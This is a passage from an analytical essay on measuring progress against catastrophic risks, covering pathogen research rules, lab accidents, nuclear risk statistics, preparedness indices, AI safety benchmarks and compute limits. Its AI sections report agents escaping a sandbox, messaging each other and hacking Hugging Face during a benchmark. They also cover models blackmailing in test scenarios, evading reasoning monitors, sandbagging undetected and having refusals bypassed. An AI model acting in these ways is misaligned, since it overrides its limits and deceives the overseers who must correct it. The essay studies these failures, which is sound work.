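| December 2017 | Review by the health department before funding work on enhanced pandemic pathogens | Three projects reviewed by 2021 |
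| May 2024 | A broader policy, due to start on 6 May 2025 | President Trump ordered its replacement the day before it started |
| May 2025 | Executive order suspending "dangerous gain-of-function" research | Still in effect until the newest rules are ready |
| July 2026 | Ban on federal money for such research | Awaiting detailed rules from each agency |

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The 2017 framework examined so few projects partly because it applied only to pathogens likely to be both highly contagious and highly lethal, and exempted work on vaccines and disease surveillance. NIH staff also decided which of their own grants to send for review, and did not send one that paid for work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. In 2021 NIH disclosed that an altered virus in that project had made mice sicker than the original, and said that the grant holder had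 failed to report this promptly. The viruses involved were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

Three reviews in about three years could mean that dangerous experiments were rare or that the filter was missing them. The later changes suggest that officials believed it was missing them, though they may have overcorrected. After the 2025 order, NIH ended its funding for such research in countries like China and suspended it elsewhere. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) that the order paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

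### The rules in force now

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for experiments that are likely to have any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful or contagious, helping it evade vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. The virologist Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven were in the Fink report. American policy therefore took 22 years to turn a list of experiments to review into a list of funding bans. Research that might have these outcomes but isn't likely to can still receive federal money if a new independent body approves it.

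The policy applies to any germ, whereas the 2012 rules covered a list of 15. That closes a gap but leaves more to judgement, because scientists must decide whether their own proposals fall under the policy. Anyone who gives a false answer could lose federal funding for up to five years, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists declare harmless. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control, told a Chinese journal, in an article carried by Huxiu, that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall accused the government of trying to scare scientists away from all infectious disease research.

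The ban is still incomplete. It formally replaced the earlier policies, but the suspended projects remain paused until NIH issues its own requirements. Those were due in November 2026, and NIH does not seem to have met the deadline. The policy works through grants, so Congress would have to pass a law to cover privately funded research. Universities that take federal money must report risky work that others pay for, while institutions that take none are only encouraged to follow the rules. A separate law that controls who may hold the most dangerous germs also applies to private laboratories and has stayed in force throughout.

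Designing a dangerous germ on a computer also remains legal and eligible for federal funding, unless the work involves a country or organisation on a government blacklist. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy doesn't ban any use of it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The rules would start to apply when someone tried to make the germ in a laboratory, which is reasonable if laboratory work remains the hard part.

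### How often laboratories have accidents

Nobody knows how many people catch diseases in laboratories. The microbiologist Robert Pike collected 3,921 cases from the published record and surveys up to the mid-1970s, 164 of them fatal. Fewer than a fifth followed a known accident. Most of the rest probably came from unseen droplets, so a system that relies on staff to report accidents will miss many infections, even if everyone is honest.

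More recent counts are smaller but cover different things. A 2024 review in *The Lancet Microbe* found published reports of 309 infections in laboratories worldwide between 2000 and 2021, about 14 a year, and 16 escapes of pathogens. American laboratories holding the most tightly regulated germs reported 727 thefts, losses or releases between 2004 and 2010, and 11 infections, none of them fatal. Only the American reports were compulsory. The low worldwide total may reflect safer laboratories, but it may also reflect underreporting, since scientists have little reason to publish their own mistakes.

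A few accidents have spread infections beyond the laboratory. In 2004 researchers in Beijing caught SARS at work, and the outbreak infected nine people, one of whom died. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou used expired disinfectant, and bacteria in its exhaust infected more than 10,000 people with brucellosis. The flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950, which is why many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

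With data this poor, experts can reach very different estimates of the danger. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby took the American record for high-containment laboratories, four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. They assumed that an infection with a flu virus enhanced to spread between people would have a 5–60% chance of starting a wider outbreak. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a 0.01–0.12% chance of starting a pandemic each year, and ten laboratories working for ten years a 1–11% chance. Fouchier replied that his staff had vaccines, respirators and other protection that the average laboratory lacked, and calculated less than one such event in 30 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. Fouchier's is less believable, because he was assessing his own laboratory and multiplied the failure rates of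 many safeguards as if one failure never made another more likely.

Reporting of laboratory accidents is still incomplete. NIH requires the institutions it funds to report accidents only in work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so a researcher infected at work with an unmodified germ may fall outside the rule. In August 2026 NIH proposed extending its biosafety policy to all biohazards, including natural germs, and took comments until October. The proposed policy would still cover only laboratories at institutions that receive NIH money.

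A death in Siberia this autumn showed how little a government has to disclose. Daria Shipilova, who worked at a plague research institute in Irkutsk, died of severe pneumonia. *Russia's plague lab mystery* (Young, 2026) reports that officials put about 200 of her contacts under quarantine or observation. The World Health Organization learned of the case from news reports and had to ask Russia about it. Russia replied that the cause was unknown, the contacts had nothing worse than minor infections, and the laboratory had had no accident, according to *The Plague That Never Wasn't* (Rasmussen, 2026). Nobody outside Russia can check whether this is true.

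### Why smallpox was easier to defeat

Ordinary disease control has a far better record. In 1967, when the World Health Organization began its intensified campaign against smallpox, the disease infected 10–15 million people a year and killed about two million. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million. America and the Soviet Union both supported it during the cold war, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine while its military was developing smallpox as a weapon.

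Smallpox was unusually easy to find. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a distinctive rash, infected people rarely passed it on before they looked ill, and no animals carried it. Health workers who found a patient could trace and vaccinate the contacts and stop the outbreak without vaccinating the whole country. The vaccine needed only one dose and survived tropical heat.

The campaign against polio shows how much the visibility of infections mattered. Polio also has good vaccines, but only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so by the time doctors see one paralysed child, the virus may have infected hundreds of other people. The campaign began in 1988, has cost many times as much as the one against smallpox, and still hasn't finished. Visibility also mattered for SARS and COVID-19. Health officials stopped SARS in 2003 without a vaccine because patients mostly became infectious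 after they felt ill. COVID-19 spread before people had symptoms, and it became permanent although scientists had vaccines within a year.

A secret weapons programme is harder to find than any of these diseases because the people running it hide it. A newly engineered pathogen would also arrive before any vaccine against it. Money and staff could defeat smallpox because the method worked and the virus did not adapt to evade inspectors. The last person to die of smallpox, Janet Parker, caught it in 1978 at the University of Birmingham's medical school, where a laboratory was studying the virus. Two official laboratories, one in America and one in Russia, now hold the remaining stocks.

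### Which rules people followed

Scientists usually complied when a rule was temporary, affected few laboratories and came from the people who paid for their work. The 1974 moratorium and the 2012 pause on flu research held even though nobody could legally enforce them. The 2014 pause held because NIH controlled the funding. Governments evaded the weapons ban when they wanted the weapons and could keep outsiders away. Rules also lapsed for reasons mostly unrelated to whether they worked. The American policies came from the executive branch, so each administration could rewrite them. Laboratories spent years preparing for a 2024 policy that a new president cancelled. The law on dangerous germs has lasted because changing it takes an act of Congress.

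Defenders of self-governance can point out that most of its successes go unrecorded, because nobody files a report when a scientist decides against an experiment. The best recent example is mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in normal cells, which immune systems might fail to recognise. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create them. Some of them had been trying to make such bacteria and stopped. The July 2026 policy banned federal funding for making mirror organisms about 19 months after the warning, compared with 22 years for the Fink report. According to Huxiu, some scientists still disagree about a ban at this stage.

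Mirror life was an easy case, though. Nobody could yet make the bacteria, few careers depended on them, and the scientists who understood the danger were the ones who would have done the work. Norms did not stop David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta from rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox thought to be extinct in nature, using mail-order DNA fragments. They published the method in 2018, although other scientists warned that it could help someone recreate smallpox. Tonix, an American drug company that wanted a better vaccine, paid for the work, so a ban on federal funding probably would not have stopped it.

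## Measuring progress when catastrophes are rare

Health workers fighting smallpox could see within weeks whether a method worked. That is how they discovered, during a vaccine shortage in eastern Nigeria in 1966, that vaccinating patients' contacts was enough to stop an outbreak.

People who work on nuclear war, engineered pandemics or advanced AI need feedback on their interventions before a catastrophe happens. Without it, they can't tell useful interventions from useless ones and will keep funding both. Doubling such a field's budget may then mostly increase spending on useless interventions.

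### What 81 years of peace can show

Suppose the chance of nuclear war has been p in every year since 1945. The chance of n years without one would then be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still fits the record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one at which such a long peace would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. From 81 years of peace, we can conclude only that the yearly risk is probably below 3/81, or about 3.7%. At that rate, a war would be more likely than not within 19 years. The calculation also assumes the risk is the same every year, but 1962, when America and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over missiles in Cuba, must have been far more dangerous than most.

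Changes in the risk are even harder to see. Suppose a treaty halved the yearly risk, from 0.2% to 0.1%. The chance of getting through the next 81 years without a war would be 92% with the treaty and 85% without it. Someone who thought at first that the treaty was as likely to have worked as failed would be only 52% confident that it had worked after 81 years without a war.

With a reasonable test, we would have at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a useless treaty worked and an 80% chance of detecting a successful one. That would take about 9,000 years of observation. Over that period we would expect about 18 wars at the higher rate and nine at the lower, and such counts often vary by three or four through chance. More frequent events require less observation, but telling a 3% yearly chance of a pandemic from a 1.5% chance would still take about 600 years.

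### Proxies in the older fields

Since nobody can wait that long, each field watches proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for the risk.

| Field | Proxy | How often new data arrive | How closely it follows the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Emissions, carbon dioxide in the air, temperature | Daily to yearly | Closely |
| Nuclear war | Warhead counts | Yearly | Loosely; better for the size of a war than for its likelihood |
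| | Near misses | Rarely, and often decades late | Unclear |
| Pandemics | Natural outbreaks | Many times a year | Fairly closely for natural pandemics, barely for engineered ones |
| | Preparedness scores | Every few years | Weakly among countries of similar wealth |
| Advanced AI | Benchmarks | Within hours | Loosely; many mainly follow general ability |
| | Red-teaming and evaluations before release | Within days or weeks | Fairly closely for misuse, unclear for loss of control |
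| | Incidents | Dozens so far | Fairly closely for current systems |

Climate researchers have by far the best proxies for progress. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27–0.63°C. A policy that saves a billion tonnes a year for 30 years would therefore avoid roughly 0.014°C of warming. Temperature records couldn't confirm this, because natural swings such as El Niño move the yearly average by a tenth of a degree or more, but researchers can estimate it from the emissions saved. They are much less sure how many people a given amount of warming would kill.

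Nuclear analysts can count warheads, but the count helps little in estimating how likely a war is. Near misses are more direct evidence. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, and the public heard about it only years later. Airlines learn a lot from near misses because pilots report thousands of them. Nuclear analysts know of a few dozen, and they can read Petrov's decision as a sign that the system nearly failed or that it worked. Deterrence is even harder to assess. Fujimoto and Benz quote the historians Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels, who observe that it "succeeds when nothing happens".

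Pandemic workers get regular practice from natural outbreaks, which show how quickly officials notice a disease and contain it. They have no such practice with engineered pathogens. Between outbreaks, governments also want to know how ready they are, and researchers have tried to score their readiness.

### How the Global Health Security Index fared against COVID-19

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, about two months before doctors noticed COVID-19. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms, and risk environment, including how well the government works. The United States ranked first, and more than a million people there later died of COVID-19.

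In an early comparison, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between a country's score and either its speed in detecting the virus or its death toll. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which looked at deaths. Seven linked higher scores to more deaths and three linked them to fewer. One study is counted in both groups because the pattern reversed during the pandemic.

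Much of this was a counting problem. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared the deaths that countries reported up to the end of 2021 with modelled estimates of the true number. On average, high-income countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. If two countries at those averages had each lost 1,000 people per million, the richer one would have reported about 750 and the poorer one about 90, making the richer one look far worse.

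Ledesma and colleagues then corrected for missing deaths, age and national income. After these corrections, a 10% higher score was associated with about 16% fewer deaths in the first 100 days and 10% fewer in the first 300, though the second result was only borderline significant. One co-author works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the corrected figures depend on a model. But the direction agrees with *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022), which looked at major European Union countries and Britain. In those countries, the correlation between score and death rate was +0.52 early in the pandemic, close to zero by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021.

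Even if higher scores do go with fewer deaths, preparedness may have little to do with it. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) counted excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the number predicted by the 2015 to 2019 trend, to avoid the problem of unreported COVID-19 deaths. Across 59 countries, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Among advanced economies alone, and among emerging ones alone, the link was no longer statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies scored about ten points higher on average and also had fewer excess deaths, so Index scores largely reflected wealth and good institutions.

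Higher scores in two categories, early detection and risk environment, did predict fewer excess deaths in 2021. A health minister can fund better detection but can't change how well the whole country is run. So even after COVID-19 and several years of analysis, a minister who raises a country's score by ten points can't know how many lives that would save in the next pandemic.

### Whether AI benchmarks measure safety

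AI developers have far more measurements. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which anyone can score a model. In red-teaming, people or programs look for ways past a model's safeguards, as an attacker would. Evaluations before release combine both with tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking.

A rising safety score is useful feedback only if it reflects work on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether it does. They gave 26 chat models a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100%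 means the more capable a model is, the worse it does on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts; used in research on supervising stronger systems | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knows everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
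| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just echo the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of only about 68% with each other, so the benchmarks in the top four rows are hardly distinguishable from tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues put around half of the safety benchmarks they examined in this group. A company can raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a bigger model and call the result progress on safety, a practice they named safetywashing. The scoring formula can matter as much as the property being tested. One common measure of calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence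 matches how often it is right, correlated 96% with accuracy, and another only 20%.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. If bigger models are more truthful, that part of the problem shrinks without extra safety work, and a funder should spend the next dollar on something else. The rows with negative correlations are better targets, because those problems get worse as models scale up. The weapons row needs careful interpretation, though, because it measures knowledge, and the trial of AI help for laboratory novices suggests that knowledge doesn't easily turn into practical skill.

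Research since then has mostly made progress harder to judge. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and picks out the unsafe ones. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

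The three benchmarks that most models completed also ranked the same 18 models quite differently. The small model Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a weak model can score well by failing at the tasks. A small sample initially misled Wang and colleagues, who saw a strong trade-off between these two benchmarks with seven models (a correlation of −0.64) that vanished with 18 (+0.02).

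Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 test only known dangers in predetermined ways. Just two could reveal a danger that nobody had anticipated. Most report a simple pass rate, without asking how bad a failure would be or how often people make the request in real life. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the two rates:

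expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that type

One model refused 98% of requests about self-harm and 95% of hateful requests. Hateful requests are almost three times as common, so despite the similar refusal rates, the model would answer about six times as many of them.

Models can also often recognise that they are in a test, so good behaviour there is weaker evidence than it looks.

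### Whether cheap experiments make up for this

The case for optimism is that AI researchers can run an experiment in an afternoon and repeat it the next day, while nuclear analysts can't rerun the Cuban missile crisis. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues worked even faster. The rule of three applies to tests as well as years, and a company can run more tests. If 3,000 realistic trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%, and three million trials without a failure would lower that limit to one in a million.

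Some results suggest that researchers can use this feedback to make systems safer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of work on agents, reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than growth in general capability would predict. Safety prompts do less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that they typically lowered the rate of unsafe actions by only 5–10%, and that agents often took actions they recognised as unsafe.

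Three million trials without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate only for the model tested, under the test conditions. That limit may not hold for next year's model, which is a different system. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure to appear only in systems far more capable than any researchers have tested, and no number of experiments on weaker models would rule out such a failure.

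How much this matters depends on whether misbehaviour grows gradually with capability. If it does, researchers will see mild versions first and can work on them. Wang and colleagues measured how often models chose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among their first 21 models, the more capable ones behaved worse (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety), but with 40 models the correlation was −0.16, which chance could explain. Differences between individual models were much larger. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Developers' choices may therefore matter more than capability alone, at least at these models' level of capability. Fictional scenarios are a limited guide, but in July 2026 developers got a real case.

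### What OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face attack

The attack began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The company ran the agents on isolated computers, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents that were stuck found flaws in the server that supplied their software, used it to leave messages for one another, and reached the internet through it. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 unsolved ones.

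Most of these agents already had the right answer. They had read ExploitGym's public code and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so attacking another company didn't raise the agents' scores.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message, during training |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
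| 4–8 July | Agents' activity crashes the server; engineers rebuild it; agents get back online the same day |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flags unusual activity |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and says so publicly |

Sixty-eight days passed between the first message and the alert. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Feedback had existed since May, but the people who saw it did not pass it to those who could have acted on it.

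Afterwards, OpenAI's engineers reviewed records of an earlier training run and found that agents had increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden files and grading code, and that training had then rewarded this. This minor cheating had probably made serious cheating more likely. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the same finding. The engineers also built a new test that measures how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. Researchers who study nuclear war could not have recreated a near miss and measured the effect of a remedy within six weeks, as OpenAI did.

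OpenAI also now requires automated monitors to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever those models use tools in training or evaluations. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. New training rewards agents for stopping or asking when a task is broken, and teaches them to distrust instructions from other agents. The company paused some training for models it planned to release and held back its largest planned run, which suggests it took the episode seriously.

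OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This claim deserves less weight than some others because its researchers had improved those monitors using what they knew about the incident. The agents also made no great effort to hide. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Monitors that read reasoning will work only as long as models keep writing it in a form that people can follow.

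The attack also undermines the claim that experiments on AI are cheap. Testing a model costs little if it can't break out of its computer, but a model that can requires much stronger isolation, constant monitoring and staff ready to stop it at any hour. OpenAI's agents used a dangerous ability on another company during the test that should have warned OpenAI about that ability. As models improve, each round of testing will probably cost more and carry more risk, and a realistic test of whether a system could take over many computers at once may be too dangerous to run.

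Incident counts could become a useful proxy, but like reported COVID-19 deaths, they depend on how hard people look, so the companies that look hardest will find the most. METR's list of 44 incidents could double next year because agents behave worse or because more companies install monitors. If monitors found 10 incidents in a million agent runs one year and 20 in ten million the next, the count would double but the rate would fall by 80%. Calculating these rates would require companies to publish how many runs they monitored as well as what they found.

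## How long risk reductions last

A precaution can pass every test today and stop working later. Durability, meaning how long a reduction in risk lasts once achieved, can matter as much as the size of the reduction. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year. One intervention halves that risk for 3 years, and another cuts it by a tenth for 30 years:

half for 3 years: 0.5 points × 3 = 1.5 percentage points

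a tenth for 30 years: 0.1 points × 30 = 3 percentage points

The weaker intervention removes twice as much risk in total, although it reduces next year's risk by only a fifth as much. Upkeep costs can reverse this ranking. If each intervention costs $10 million for every year it runs, the stronger one costs $30 million over 3 years and the weaker one costs $300 million over 30 years, so the stronger one removes five times as much risk per dollar. The weaker intervention is more cost-effective only if its effect mostly lasts without continued spending.

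### What lasts in the older fields

Reductions in climate risk can last longest. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2013 that 15–40% of the carbon dioxide people emit this century will still be in the air after 1,000 years, so each tonne never emitted prevents warming for a very long time. But the fuel has to stay in the ground, and one country may burn coal that another leaves unburned.

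Cheap solar power is harder to undo. A government can end subsidies or tax imported panels, but engineers will still know how to make cheap ones. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, but that didn't make solar power more expensive for other countries.

Dismantled warheads are easier to replace. The United States stores more than 10,000 plutonium cores from old weapons in Texas and could reuse some of them in new warheads. Diluting bomb-grade uranium is harder to reverse, because a country would have to enrich it again before using it in weapons. Treaties depend on continued consent. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice, and New START expired. But even after a treaty ends, countries need years to replace the missiles they destroyed under it.

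Work on pandemics produces both permanent and very short-lived gains. Eradicating smallpox has saved the world the cost of vaccinating against it ever since, but hardly anyone born since 1980 has had the vaccine, so an escape from a laboratory would now do more damage. Ventilation can last as long as the building if someone changes the filters, and it works against new germs. Stockpiles expire or run down. The American government gave out about 85 million respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. Flu vaccines need updating every year because the virus keeps changing.

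Precautions against AI risk resemble flu vaccines in this respect, since developers release new models every few months.

### Safety techniques on more capable models

Monitors such as OpenAI's read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called this a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents, as Gizmodo later reported.

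About a year later the method had weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the new model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests where OpenAI told it to get past the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed.

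OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, so it may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where nobody told it to cheat, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The drop probably reflects better behaviour, but a model that is better at hiding misbehaviour would also receive fewer flags.

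A design choice in Astra could speed up the loss of readable reasoning across the industry. The model uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network several times, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

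The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to OpenAI's report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was even better at evading monitors in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI had to change how the model refuses high-risk requests after finding that its resistance to jailbreaks had got worse.

Developers can replace a method that fails, but this takes work. OpenAI, for example, wants ways to audit models that don't rely on reading their reasoning. Suppose researchers develop ten useful safety methods a year, and half of all existing methods stop working each year. The number of working methods levels off at about 20 (10 + 5 + 2.5 + …), however long the field continues. If methods lasted indefinitely, the field would have 300 after 30 years. Doubling the number of researchers would double that level, but much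 of their work would go into replacing methods that had failed.

### What a compute limit covers after three years

Suppose governments ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations because a model trained with that many would be dangerous. If better algorithms and data cut the computation needed to train an equally capable model threefold a year, training one will take 1/27 as much after three years (3³ = 27). If they cut it sixfold a year, it will take 1/216 as much (6³ = 216).

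The table shows what training the same model would require after three years at different rates. The last column gives the training time on 1,000 H100 chips, a cluster too small for satellites to identify. Today, training the model on such a cluster would take about eight years.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Fall over three years | Operations then needed | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
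| 2-fold | 8-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1 year |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 months |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 13 days |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 10²³ | 3 days |
| 60-fold | 216,000-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 20 minutes |

At any of these rates, the dangerous model would soon fall under the limit. Governments could keep lowering the limit to match, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

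Nobody knows which row is right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that imply falls of roughly three- or fourfold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives 3.5-fold. A February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter gives a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a median of about tenfold from direct comparisons of models, but the individual results range from 2-fold to 400-fold and the paper treats the method as unreliable.

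*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimate, about 60-fold a year. It measures how fast the computing power needed to match an earlier model's abilities falls. This is the right measure for a treaty, because a cheat could be trying to copy a known dangerous model.

Algorithmic progress might slow if a treaty stopped training runs from growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help more at larger scale: a new network design and a better balance between model size and training data. Without larger runs, such changes would save less compute, so a limit would stay effective for longer. Epoch AI's newsletter takes the argument seriously but notes that it extrapolates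 about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Better training data probably explains much of the recent progress, and developers could keep improving data under a treaty.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that to hold back AI for more than a few months, governments would have to restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges five almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the training of a dangerous model. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so a government could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous one. Barnett considers four of the 15 reversible, including refusing inspections. A government that delays a treaty can change its mind later, but it can't undo what researchers learned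 in the meantime.

### How long safeguards on closed models hold

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on their own computers, so they can block harmful requests and ban users. Other developers publish open-weight models. Anyone can download these and remove their safeguards, as researchers did with Llama 2 Chat, and nobody can recall the copies. The safeguards on a closed model therefore keep an ability from criminals only until an open-weight model has the same ability.

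Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

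Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest figure, from 16 October. It puts GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and late May. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is now growing or shrinking. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the previous GLM model significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April.

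A half-year delay before an open-weight model catches up with a new closed model is useful if defenders spend it fixing flaws. If they repair 40% of the flaws that the closed model can exploit in that time, the benefit outlasts the safeguard. They have to work quickly. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Rules on closed models alone can't make the delay last longer, and the White House's voluntary review of cyber risks reportedly leaves out open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

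### Why a pause could become harder to keep

An agreement between two countries to stop developing more capable AI could weaken even if both kept to it. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* with a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both pause development but continue safety research and keep adding chips, so each country's compute doubles every six months.

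The follower can cheat on the pause by secretly restarting its programme. It would advance through its own research and by learning from the leader's, though it would have less to learn from the leader as the gap closed. If it restarted at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. A year later it would have four times as many chips and need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, although the gap between the two countries' models wouldn't have changed. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader therefore has to discover the cheating and respond.

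Inspectors can deter cheating if they are likely enough to find it in time. Let r be the average number of discoveries a month while a secret programme runs, and w the number of months it needs to catch up:

chance of discovery in time = 1 − e^(−r × w)

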